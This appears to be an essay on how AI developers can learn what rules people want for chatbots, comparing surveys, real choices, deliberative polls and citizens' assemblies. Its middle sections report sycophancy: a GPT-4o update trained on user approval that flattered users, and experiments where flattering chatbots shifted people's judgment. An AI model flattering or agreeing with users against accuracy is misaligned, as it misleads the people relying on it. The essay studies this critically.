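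A person can consistently call an act moral and oppose a law that requires it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could increase deaths overall if it put people off driverless cars, which might otherwise prevent most accidents. A strict rule for one company's chatbot could similarly send users to a less careful rival. The averages can't show whether participants opposed the law because it might lead to more deaths or simply because they didn't want to be sacrificed.

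Every answer was hypothetical, so none of these differences measures hypothetical bias. Participants earned 25 cents each, and their answers did not lead to any car purchase or change in the law. Their answers about buying may be no more reliable than their answers about morality. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the large gap in the sixth survey reflects early reactions to a new issue and may not last.

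### How well the driverless-car result holds up

Later studies found a gap between judging and buying in some conditions but not in others. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China about several programs. About 56% would design a minimizing car and 44% would buy one. The protective car was no more popular, with 39% willing to design it and 42% to buy it.

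Sui's participants much preferred a mixed program, which 84% would design and 77% would buy. It protects the owner whenever the owner's life is at stake, and otherwise saves the larger number of pedestrians. In a choice between the owner and five pedestrians, the mixed car and the protective car would both protect the owner. The mixed car may have been more popular because of how it treats pedestrians in other crashes, because its description mentioned saving the many, or because participants always saw it last. An AI developer should be wary of similar effects when two proposed rules differ more in wording than in what the chatbot would do.

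Self-interest may also be weaker than the original surveys suggest. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the minimizing car, and that most cars carry only a driver. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that people favored whichever side they imagined being on, but that most would sacrifice the passenger even from the passenger's viewpoint. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, also found people surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves.

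In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people steer a virtual car instead of asking them what they would do. Participants generally spared the larger group. Steering a virtual car is closer to real behavior than filling in a survey, but participants still risked nothing.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) made a more basic criticism of Bonnefon and colleagues in a commentary also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*. They objected that scenarios placing participants inside the car ignore that car buyers are pedestrians too. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (*Autonomous Vehicles*) then tested this point in experiments with 300 people each. In the first, participants divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and one that would drive on and kill ten pedestrians. Those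 who read that they were the passenger put an average of about £20,000 on the swerving car, while those who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians put about £40,000 on it. A second experiment had similar results.

Martin and colleagues conclude that people's moral judgments and purchases no longer conflict once they consider both the passenger's and the pedestrian's perspective. But a real buyer knows that she will be inside her own car and that the pedestrians it spares will nearly always be other people. Only a rule for everyone's cars would protect her when she crosses the road. The researchers told participants that they might be on either side of the crash, which made the purchase resemble a vote on such a rule. Their result is therefore better evidence of what people would want as citizens than of what they would buy, although the choice was still hypothetical.

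### Choosing a rule before knowing whom it helps

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles for society as if they didn't know their own place in it, a thought experiment he called the veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied it to an AI assistant in five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees for a bonus in a group of four, where some positions were much more productive than others. The participant decided whether the assistant should help the worst-placed members or maximize the harvest by helping the best-placed. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

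In four of the five studies, participants who didn't know their position were more likely to choose to help the worst-placed than those who knew it. After the harvest, the researchers assigned everyone a new position and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-placed would now lose by that choice. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position chose the same principle again, compared with 30% of those who had known it.

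This comes close to asking whether people still endorse an AI rule once it works against them. Participants believed the first choice involved real money, but the second was hypothetical. The two groups facing the second question were also made up of different kinds of people. Many who had known they were badly placed had probably chosen to help the worst-placed out of self-interest, so they had little reason to stick with that choice when their luck changed. Weidinger and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't show that the veil made anyone's views firmer, but it suggests that a developer will get more lasting answers if people don't know in advance which side of a rule they will be on. Even behind the veil, a third of those who chose to help the worst-placed later changed their minds.

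### One constitution for yourself and one for the country

If people think about chatbots as both users and citizens, some should prefer one set of rules for themselves and another for the public. Researchers at Duke University asked people about both in *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, January 2026). They were testing Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that uses language models to write a constitution from the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot reply to another and from general statements they wrote about how AI should behave.

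The researchers compared a ten-principle grounded constitution, made this way, with one from an older method that infers principles only from which replies people preferred. The older method produced principles about clear, detailed and helpful answers. The grounded constitution also covered accuracy, impartiality and harmful information.

Of the 51 people who compared the two constitutions, 41 preferred the grounded one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI behavior for the US population. Ten preferred the other in each case. With a sample this small, 41 out of 51 is compatible with true support from about 68% to 89%.

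Many people may also have changed their answers even though the totals match. Bell and colleagues don't report how many individuals answered the two questions differently. It could have been as few as one or as many as 21, if ten people switched to the grounded constitution when choosing for the country and eleven switched away from it. Even if everyone who switched had moved in the same direction, the difference would have been significant at the 5% level only if at least six people had switched. The study could therefore have missed a real shift of ten percentage points.

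Some participants do seem to have changed perspective, judging by their written reasons. Thirteen mentioned fairness when choosing for the country, compared with seven when choosing for themselves. Eight mentioned safety for the country and five for themselves. Fewer mentioned tone for the country, five compared with nine. The differences are small but in the direction one would expect if people were thinking about others.

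The study was also an easy case because neither constitution clearly asked participants to accept a worse answer for someone else's benefit. Most people want accurate information for themselves and for everyone else. Participants also answered the personal question first, which may have encouraged them to repeat their answer. A better test would vary the order of the questions and use a rule where users' interests conflict with other people's, such as a refusal to discuss dangerous doses.

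### Delegates and trustees

A developer that stops treating behavior as the standard may be tempted to decide for itself what people would want on reflection. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who follow their own judgment of what is best. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two roles in AI systems that vote on people's behalf.

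They used a language model to invent 100 American voters, then had four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic vote for them on policies such as immigration and vaccination. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. In one version, the researchers combined the scores like this:

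value of a yes = s₀ + α × s₁ + α² × s₂ + … + α⁵ × s₅

Here s₀ is the score for the first five years, s₁ the score for the next five, and so on. The weight α runs from 0, which ignores everything after the first period, to 1, which counts all periods equally. They calculated the total for a no vote in the same way, and the trustee voted for the option with the higher total.

The choice of α, the weight someone else gives to a person's future, can decide the vote. Suppose there are only two periods, and a safety rule scores 40 now and 80 later, while having no rule scores 60 now and 50 later. If α is 0.5, the rule loses by 80 to 85. If α is 1, it wins by 120 to 110, even though the person's opinion hasn't changed.

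Trustees that emphasized the long term generally agreed more with experts on questions where experts mostly agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on contested questions, they moved toward the model's default, the position it voted for when no voter was specified. Agreement with that default rose from 63% to 83% for one of the larger models. It rose from 19% to 62% for Republican voters, on average across the models, and fell slightly for Democrats.

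The gain in expert agreement may not reflect better judgment about voters' interests, because the models' defaults already matched the experts on every consensus question. A trustee that just gave its own opinions would have got the same result. Since the voters were fictional, Fulay and colleagues could not ask them whether they felt well represented.

A trustee of this kind also differs from Sagoff's citizen, who decides for herself what would be right for everyone. The trustee estimates, on the voter's behalf, what would benefit her over 30 years, which is still a private interest. OpenAI's staff acted as trustees when they turned down participants' proposal for more tailored political content.

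### Two meanings of endorsement

Asking whether people endorse a rule can mean asking whether they would choose it for themselves, or whether they would vote for it knowing that it binds everyone, including them. Someone can answer yes to either question and no to the other. The student would vote for the rule against chatbots writing essays but wouldn't follow it if other students didn't have to. A recovering gambler might set his own chatbot to refuse betting advice but vote against imposing that on other adults.

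Whether it matters more to ask people as users or as citizens depends on the rule. A developer setting a default should know whether users would choose it, since they can change it. For a hard rule, which users can't change, the developer should know how they would vote. In both cases, the people surveyed need to know what they and others would lose under the rule.

Questions that ask people as citizens and questions that ask them as users need separate checks for hypothetical bias. If 70% of people say they would vote for a refusal rule, but only 30% turn on the same refusals in their own settings, the 40-point gap compares a vote with a private choice, so it doesn't measure hypothetical bias. To find the bias in the 70%, a developer would have to compare it with the result of a binding vote on the same rule.

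## The case for learning from choices instead of answers

Users don't cast binding votes on chatbot rules, but developers have plenty of evidence about what users do. Users click to approve or disapprove of replies, rephrase a question after a refusal, change their settings, or leave for another product. Some economists and AI researchers would rather learn from this behavior, and from how people fare afterwards, than from surveys. To decide how cautious a chatbot should be about medicines, a developer would track what users do after a refusal and what happens to them, instead of asking people to imagine being refused. But people sometimes choose things that don't serve them well, and chatbots that flatter their users are a well-studied example.

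### Lottery choices and written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI agent learns more about people from their choices or from their instructions. They recruited US adults online. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, for example between a certain sum and a gamble on a larger one. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. Ellis and Huang analyzed the results for 267 participants, after excluding those who wrote useless instructions or pasted text into the instruction box.

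For each participant, the researchers gave one agent the first 13 choices and another the written instructions, and checked how often each agent predicted the new choices.

| What the agent knew about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy problems | 68% |
| The participant's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
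| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 74% and 71% is small but statistically clear. An agent given no information about a participant got 65% right, so the choices added 9 percentage points and the instructions added 6. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from harder problems, or from problems designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Two choices from easy problems were not enough, presumably because nearly everyone makes the same choices on them.

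Participants' preferences could be put into words, since the agent that followed AI-written instructions did about as well as the one that saw the choices. Those instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own, so people probably left out much of what mattered to them.

Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Participants also picked one of the two agents to decide for them. Among those without a tie, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. A developer therefore can't count on users to know whether their words or their choices represent them better.

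### Failing to express a preference and misreporting it

At the end of the study, Ellis and Huang randomly drew either one of the participant's own later choices or a choice an agent had made for the participant, and played the chosen lottery for real money. Careless instructions could therefore cost a participant money, just as careless choices could, so the three-point gap can't be hypothetical bias. It shows that people have difficulty expressing what they want.

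People fail to express a preference when they try to convey it but leave part out. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveler who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. She does want a cheap flight, but she didn't think to mention layovers. People misreport a preference when their answer differs from what they would choose if their choice had consequences. For example, a traveler might say in a survey that he would pay extra to offset his emissions, then decline when he books. Better questions might have led the first traveler to mention layovers, but they would not make the second pay for the offset.

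AI surveys may have both problems. Participants in Anthropic's pilot wrote or voted on one-line principles, and "be as helpful as possible" leaves out as much as "buy the cheapest flight". The participants also had nothing at stake. Ranking sample replies, as people did in OpenAI's study, makes a preference easier to express but adds no consequences. A developer that replaced written principles with hypothetical choices would therefore fix only the problem of expression.

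An experimenter could separate hypothetical bias from the difficulty of expression by asking for both instructions and choices, with and without payment. The difference between paid and unpaid choices would measure hypothetical bias, and the difference between paid choices and paid instructions would measure the difficulty of expression. Ellis and Huang ran only the paid half, using choices between lotteries, which have no socially desirable answer. They leave for future research the cases where people want to give a socially desirable answer, which are common among AI rules.

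### What people ask for and what they reward

Chatbot replies are more complicated than lotteries. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how important they found seven qualities of AI replies, such as being factual or safe. The same people then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models on a 100-point scale. The strongest predictor of a high rating was length, which was not among the seven qualities. Among replies to the same question, those one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher.

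The apparent gap between what people say they want and what they choose depends on how researchers measure each quality. People who cared more about a quality did not, on average, give higher ratings to replies that scored well on simple text measures of it, such as a count of numbers and capitalized words for factual content. They did favor models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. Concrete requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. Developers may therefore learn more by asking people whether they want longer or shorter answers than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

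Individual histories were less useful than the lottery experiment might suggest. Participants had a median of six conversations, and the best kind of personal information improved predictions of their rankings by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better general model that used no personal information. Two lottery choices can reveal someone's attitude to risk, but it is hard to tell from a few ratings why a person preferred one reply to another, because replies differ in so many ways.

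People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted help, yet it had almost no relation to their choices. Observing choices would correct this kind of honest mistake, which payment might not. That is a good argument for observing choices when a rule concerns something users notice immediately, such as length or layout.

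### A chatbot trained on approval

OpenAI learned in April 2025 how approval can mislead a developer. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by scoring their replies and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

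Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company sided with the users and released it. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later called the release "the wrong call". Its own Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the written rule was a better guide to what the company wanted than its users' approval.

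The clicks may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and its explanation was an early assessment. Some users may also have wanted more affirmation. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all.

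Other data suggest that people favor flattering replies only modestly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences between AI replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Preferring agreement in those cases doesn't show that people want to be flattered when they are wrong.

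### What flattery does to people who like it

Controlled experiments can compare how much people like a flattering reply with how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either did or did not take their side. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering version were about one point more convinced that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

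Nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts, so the experiment shows that flattery changed people's judgment, but not that it made each person's judgment worse. A companion experiment with 804 people found similar results using written disputes in which most outside readers had judged the narrator to be wrong. In both experiments, participants reported their intentions, and the researchers did not check whether anyone apologized or went back to the chatbot. People rated the flattering and non-flattering versions as equally objective (Stanford University, 2026).

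In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots: a flattering one, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A separate experiment randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of these chatbots or to none for three weeks. Users of the flattering version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people.

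Two other studies suggest that people don't want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before some decisions, participants talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more flattering. They then said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the choice for a random 1% of them. Demand was slightly lower for the more flattering chatbot, though this result was only marginally significant. People also found that chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

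The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the option a person was leaning toward than against it, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had predicted the opposite. Even the more flattering chatbot did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Its arguments still contained useful information, even if they were one-sided.

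Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar limit. Participants used a chatbot to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. The chatbot was in its default form, one of two more flattering forms, or an "objective" form that put accuracy first. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time and the default 59.6%. Participants still found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the default.

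These results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. People tended to prefer some flattery to none, but the ordinary chatbots already flattered them, and adding more didn't help. The subject probably matters too. A person upset about a quarrel may want comfort, while someone choosing an investment has more reason to want the facts.

### Whether the same people want flattery

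None of these experiments asked people whether they wanted a flattering chatbot and then observed the same people choosing one. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 228 people said validation and emotional support mattered much more to them from close friends and family than from AI, but the 500 people who chose among the three chatbots were a different group. The dataset Chen and colleagues used includes both priorities and ratings from the same people, but flattery was not one of the seven qualities.

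It is therefore too early to conclude that people say they want honesty but choose flattery. A person could, without contradiction, want true answers about medicines and kind words about a quarrel, and a survey question about "truthfulness" wouldn't separate the two.

An experiment on warning labels comes closer to testing an informed choice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to return to it, so some of its appeal depended on people not knowing it was flattering them. But the warning didn't reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to make amends, although the experiment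 can't rule out a small effect.

### Real choices that people would not endorse

Economists trust real choices because people have a reason to get them right. That reason is not enough if people are mistaken about the consequences. Suppose a woman has quarreled with her sister and can ask either a flattering chatbot or a candid one for advice. She will pick the flattering one if:

extra enjoyment > how much she thinks candor would raise the chance of making up × value of making up

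Suppose she would pay $3 for the extra enjoyment and $100 to make up with her sister. If she thinks candid advice would raise the chance of making up by 1 percentage point, that advice is worth $1 to her, so she picks flattery. If the true figure is 10 points, candid advice is worth $10, and she would have picked it had she known. Her choice was real and she had every reason to choose well, but it reflected her mistaken belief as well as her values. A developer that made the chatbot more flattering because of choices like hers would give her something she would reject if she understood it.

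Data from actual use suggest that people don't always discover such mistakes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those with signs that users had adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and many of these users said they regretted it.

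The low ratings partly reflect how the categories were defined, because the researchers often identified harmful actions from users' expressions of regret. They also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, the pattern fits the simple explanation that people withdraw their approval only when they notice a harm. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) similarly reports that novices solving technical problems mostly failed to notice how a flattering assistant affected them. One participant who did notice the difference said the less flattering version "figures out what you actually want".

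People can also keep choosing something after they have stopped enjoying it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports four-week trials with 3,534 participants. The trials found signs that people kept wanting an AI that sought a relationship with them, even as how much they wanted it stopped matching how much they liked it. Using the AI had no discernible benefit for their mental or social health.

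A developer could respond by measuring how people fare instead of what they choose. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for human well-being, warns that flattering replies score well when people judge them soon after reading. But someone then has to decide what counts as faring well. In the three-week experiment, users of the flattering chatbot felt better after each conversation but were less satisfied with their social lives. A developer that counted only one of these effects would be acting as a trustee, using its own judgment of what is good for people.

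Choices have another weakness when a rule protects someone other than the user. If a chatbot flatters a man who has wronged his wife, she may lose an apology, but only he can rate the reply. With refusals, the daughter whose question about heart tablets went unanswered may click thumbs-down or switch to another chatbot, but a teenager kept safe by the same rule sends no signal. A developer that learned only from users' choices would see the harm its refusals caused and miss much of the harm they prevented. Choices are therefore better evidence of whether people would choose a rule for themselves than of whether they would vote to apply it to everyone.

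### Reports from people who have lived with AI

People who have used AI can also describe what happened to them, which neither a click nor a hypothetical answer reveals. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) proposes building AI evaluations from such public feedback. Dai argues that the public has important things to say about its experiences with AI, that decision-makers rarely listen, and that evaluations can influence their decisions. A test based on users' reports could check, for example, how often a chatbot refuses urgent questions like the daughter's.

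Such reports can explain why a choice was bad. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who wrote of AI flattery that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it". Records of that person's use might suggest satisfaction. Some users had stopped using AI for emotional matters, while another said they preferred "significant affirmation".

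Dai worries most about whose experiences such evaluations would represent. Chat records and Reddit posts come from people using AI in ordinary life, but they cover only users and often leave out why people asked or what happened next. Researchers can ask paid participants for those details, but academic studies typically pay at most $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and it is unclear how that affects who takes part. The choice of group can change the result. Dai describes polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

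Letting anyone submit a report avoids the need to recruit people, but those with a grievance may be much more likely to submit one. Suppose 1,000 people encounter a refusal rule and 100 of them think it is bad. If 20% of these critics send a report and only 1% of the other 900 do, the developer receives 20 reports against the rule and 9 in favor. Critics make up 10% of the people affected but send 69% of the reports. The developer can't correct for this without knowing how likely each group is to report, which can't be determined from the reports alone.

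Twenty reports could still reveal a problem that no survey designer had thought of, such as a refusal in the middle of the night. To find out how common the problem is, the developer could survey a random sample of everyone who had encountered the rule. Those people would know what the refusals were like, but their answers could still be hypothetical in another way, because they could exaggerate their approval or anger without facing any consequences. People who had been misled without realizing it would also not know to report it.

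## Whether deliberation brings answers closer to binding votes

The political scientist James Fishkin based deliberative polling on the idea that people who have never lived with a rule can still learn about it before they answer. *Considered Opinions*, an account of deliberative polls in Britain, explains that an ordinary poll shows what the public thinks, even if people have given the issue little thought. A deliberative poll tries to show what the public would think if it "thought more earnestly and had more information". The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* likewise treats changes of opinion during the event as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the same opportunity.

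Fishkin's claim is about what the public would think if it had deliberated as the sample did, so a referendum can't refute it. If a sample approves a rule after a weekend of briefings and voters then reject it, he can reply that the voters hadn't deliberated that way. A separate claim, that the sample's views predict how millions of people who did not attend will vote, is riskier because a referendum could refute it. An AI developer also needs to know whether the participants would still approve of the rule once it applied to them.

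*Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) reports that in eight deliberative polls on electricity in Texas, the average answer changed significantly on 43% of the questions that participants answered both before and after deliberating. These results count against the view of some political scientists, described in the paper, that deliberation doesn't change much. On that view, poorly informed people either use shortcuts to reach the views they would hold anyway, or make errors that cancel out across the population.

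### Which parts of the bias deliberation can reach

Deliberation should help most when a poor answer comes from not knowing something. A man who wants an AI to refuse questions about medicines because he pictures only teenagers asking them may reconsider when a pharmacist tells his group about worried relatives who call at night. Briefings can also remind people of drawbacks they had ignored, and a weekend of discussion gives those without a settled view time to form one, but deliberation can't give participants a stake in the rule.

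Deliberation could either reduce or increase the bias that comes from wanting to look good. According to Real Democracy Now's *Deliberative polling with Professor Fishkin*, participants fill in the questionnaires confidentially, so someone who spoke up for vulnerable users can oppose the rule without his group knowing. But after two days of presenting himself as someone who cares about those users, he may want his answers to match. Fishkin says that participants become more public-spirited. If that change lasts, their final answers should predict their votes better than their first ones did, but if it fades soon after they go home, deliberation will have made the hypothetical bias worse.

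### When a recommendation went to the voters

Citizens' assemblies provide a rough test, because governments have put some of the assemblies' recommendations to a public vote. An assembly resembles a deliberative poll, but it lasts for months and its members vote on a joint recommendation.

In 2004, British Columbia brought together 160 people, chosen more or less at random, to consider how the province elects its legislature. According to Redekop (2005), in *An Assessment of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*, they spent six weekends learning about electoral systems and held 50 public hearings. They then voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts with several seats. In the referendum of May 2005, almost 58% of voters supported the proposal, but it failed because the government required 60%.

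Support was therefore 95% in the assembly and 58% in the referendum, but the 37-point gap isn't a measure of hypothetical bias. It has two parts:

assembly share − referendum share = (assembly members' share with nothing at stake − assembly members' share in a binding vote) + (assembly members' share in a binding vote − public's share in a binding vote)

The part in the first pair of parentheses is hypothetical bias, and the rest is the difference between people who had studied the question and people who mostly hadn't. Hypothetical bias accounts for 5 of the 37 points if 90% of the members voted yes in the referendum, and 25 if only 70% did. Because the ballot was secret, the totals don't show which is closer to the truth.

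The 95% also overstates the members' attachment to the plan. A day earlier, they had chosen the single transferable vote over a mixed system by 123 to 31, or 80% to 20%. In the final vote, members decided only whether to recommend the winner, and most of the losing side voted yes.

Redekop, who had argued for a rival system at one of the hearings, objects that members were "no longer representative of the grassroots" once they had taken the course. Fishkin's supporters could agree, since a sample that still thought like the uninformed public would have learned nothing. But the objection is a reason not to use the sample to forecast a vote. Redekop also suspects that the teachers steered the members. Most members had never heard of the single transferable vote at the start, and only about 3% of the 1,603 written submissions from the public favored it, compared with about 60% for a mixed system.

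Ontario soon copied the exercise, British Columbia voted a second time on the same plan, and Ireland has held several referendums after similar assemblies.

| Public vote | Deliberators in favor | Voters in favor |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia 2005, single transferable vote | 95% | Almost 58% (60% needed) |
| Ontario 2007, mixed-member system | 92% | 37% (60% needed) |
| British Columbia 2009, same plan as in 2005 | 95% (in 2004) | 39% (60% needed) |
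| Ireland 2015, same-sex marriage | 79% | 62% |
| Ireland 2018, removing the constitutional limit on abortion | 87% | 66% |
| Ireland 2024, wider definition of the family | Recommended a change | 32% |
| Ireland 2024, new wording on care | Recommended a change | 26% |

Voters agreed with the deliberators in three of the seven votes. Wherever both percentages are available, support was 17 to 56 percentage points lower among voters than among deliberators. The deliberators' conclusions were therefore a poor forecast of the results, but these cases are not a representative sample because governments choose which recommendations to put to a vote.

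Changes in ballot wording explain some of the misses. The 2005 ballot, reprinted in the final report of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, asked whether the province should change to the new system "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly". A voter who knew nothing about electoral systems could say yes because she trusted the assembly. In Ontario, and in British Columbia's second vote in 2009, the ballot asked people to choose between the existing system and the proposed one, and the proposal lost badly both times. British Columbia also paid for campaigns on both sides in 2009, so the wording may not be the only cause.

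Ireland's 2024 referendum on care used different wording from what the assembly had recommended. The assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, in the home and in the wider community. The government's version said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, and some campaigners for carers and disabled people opposed it as too weak. Someone who agreed with the assembly could therefore have voted no. The near match sometimes cited from 2018 also compares answers to different questions. In the assembly, 64% favored allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, while 66% of referendum voters chose to remove the constitutional limit and let parliament legislate.

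Low turnout is a weaker explanation for the amendments' defeat. Turnout was 44% in 2024, compared with 64% in 2018. At 64% turnout, the family amendment would have passed only if about nine in ten of the extra voters had supported it, and the care amendment would have failed even if all of them had.

The Irish votes don't show that deliberation brings answers closer to a binding vote, because its answers matched the results no better or worse than ordinary opinion polls did. The polls also pointed to a yes in 2015 and 2018, and in 2024 they showed both amendments ahead in the weeks before the vote.

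### The Texas electricity polls

The Texas polls are a closer precedent for AI, because companies asked their own customers about a product and then decided for themselves what to do. The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) reports that eight electric utilities ran the polls between 1996 and 1998, as part of a planning process that the state legislature had ordered. Lehr, Guild and colleagues explain in *Listening to Customers* (2003) that each utility surveyed a random sample by telephone and then invited people to a meeting of a day or two. About 175 to 250 customers attended each meeting. Committees that included environmental groups and the oil industry agreed on the briefing materials.

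Luskin and colleagues found that the average share of factual questions participants answered correctly rose by 22 percentage points. In Corpus Christi, where Central Power and Light held the first poll, the share who knew which energy source produced most of their electricity rose from 20% to 68%. But the share who knew how much of their bill paid for fuel, which mattered for judging costs, fell from 22% to 14%.

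Many participants arrived believing that wind and solar power could replace fossil fuels cheaply, and learned that doing so on a large scale would be expensive and might make the supply less reliable. In many of the polls, fewer people then wanted their utility to pursue renewable power first, while support for saving energy rose in all eight. This is good evidence that deliberation reduces the neglect of costs, one of the main suspected causes of hypothetical bias.

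Yet across the eight polls, the share of people who said they would pay something extra for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%. Depending on the utility, the median amount ranged from $1 to $5 a month before the meetings and from $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards.

Zarnikau (2003), in *Consumer demand for 'green power' and energy efficiency*, found that the average amount people offered to pay fell after deliberation, because those who had named very large sums lowered them to more reasonable ones. For example, if five customers first offer $0, $0, $1, $4 and $45, and later offer $1, $2, $2, $5 and $20, the share willing to pay something rises from 60% to 100% and the median from $1 to $2, but the average falls from $10 to $6. A few huge overstatements also inflate the average ratios in the meta-analyses of hypothetical bias, so deliberation may remove some of the worst exaggeration.

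Part of this movement could have happened without deliberation. Lehr and colleagues report that people who had offered a lot lowered their offers and people who had offered little raised theirs. Random error would produce the same pattern, because someone who names an unusually high sum by accident will probably name a lower one next time. But random error would also give other people unusually high answers the second time, so it can't explain why the extreme answers largely disappeared, or why the share of people willing to pay something rose so much. The change of format might also have contributed, since participants answered by telephone before the meeting and on paper after it. The polls had no control group to separate these effects.

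Nobody paid anything as a result of their answer, so Lehr and colleagues treated the dollar amounts as a measure of which options people valued more. They warned that customers spend less than they say they will.

### Signing up for green power

American utilities soon offered voluntary green tariffs, under which a customer agrees to a higher bill and the utility buys or builds more renewable power. Swezey and Bird (2001), in *Utility Green-Pricing Programs*, found that in more than half of the programs, fewer than 1% of customers had joined. The most successful programs mostly reached 3% to 4%, and one passed 7%.

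The Austin Chronicle's *Winds of Change* reports that over 80% of customers polled by Central and South West, the Texas company that owned three of the eight utilities, said they would pay up to $1 a month more for renewable energy. The company offered a green tariff in San Angelo in 1997, and by February 1999 it had 180 subscribers, about 0.5% of those eligible. The company declined to renew the tariff in 1999, partly because customers showed little interest. A manager at another Texas utility told the newspaper that people love having the option, but that fewer take part "when the bill shows up".

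Exaggeration may not be the only reason at least 79 of every 80 supporters did not subscribe. The smallest package in San Angelo cost $5 a month, five times the sum in the poll. It also bought power from a small hydroelectric plant that was already running, so subscribing did not obviously make the air any cleaner. Most customers had not been to a meeting and may barely have noticed the offer.

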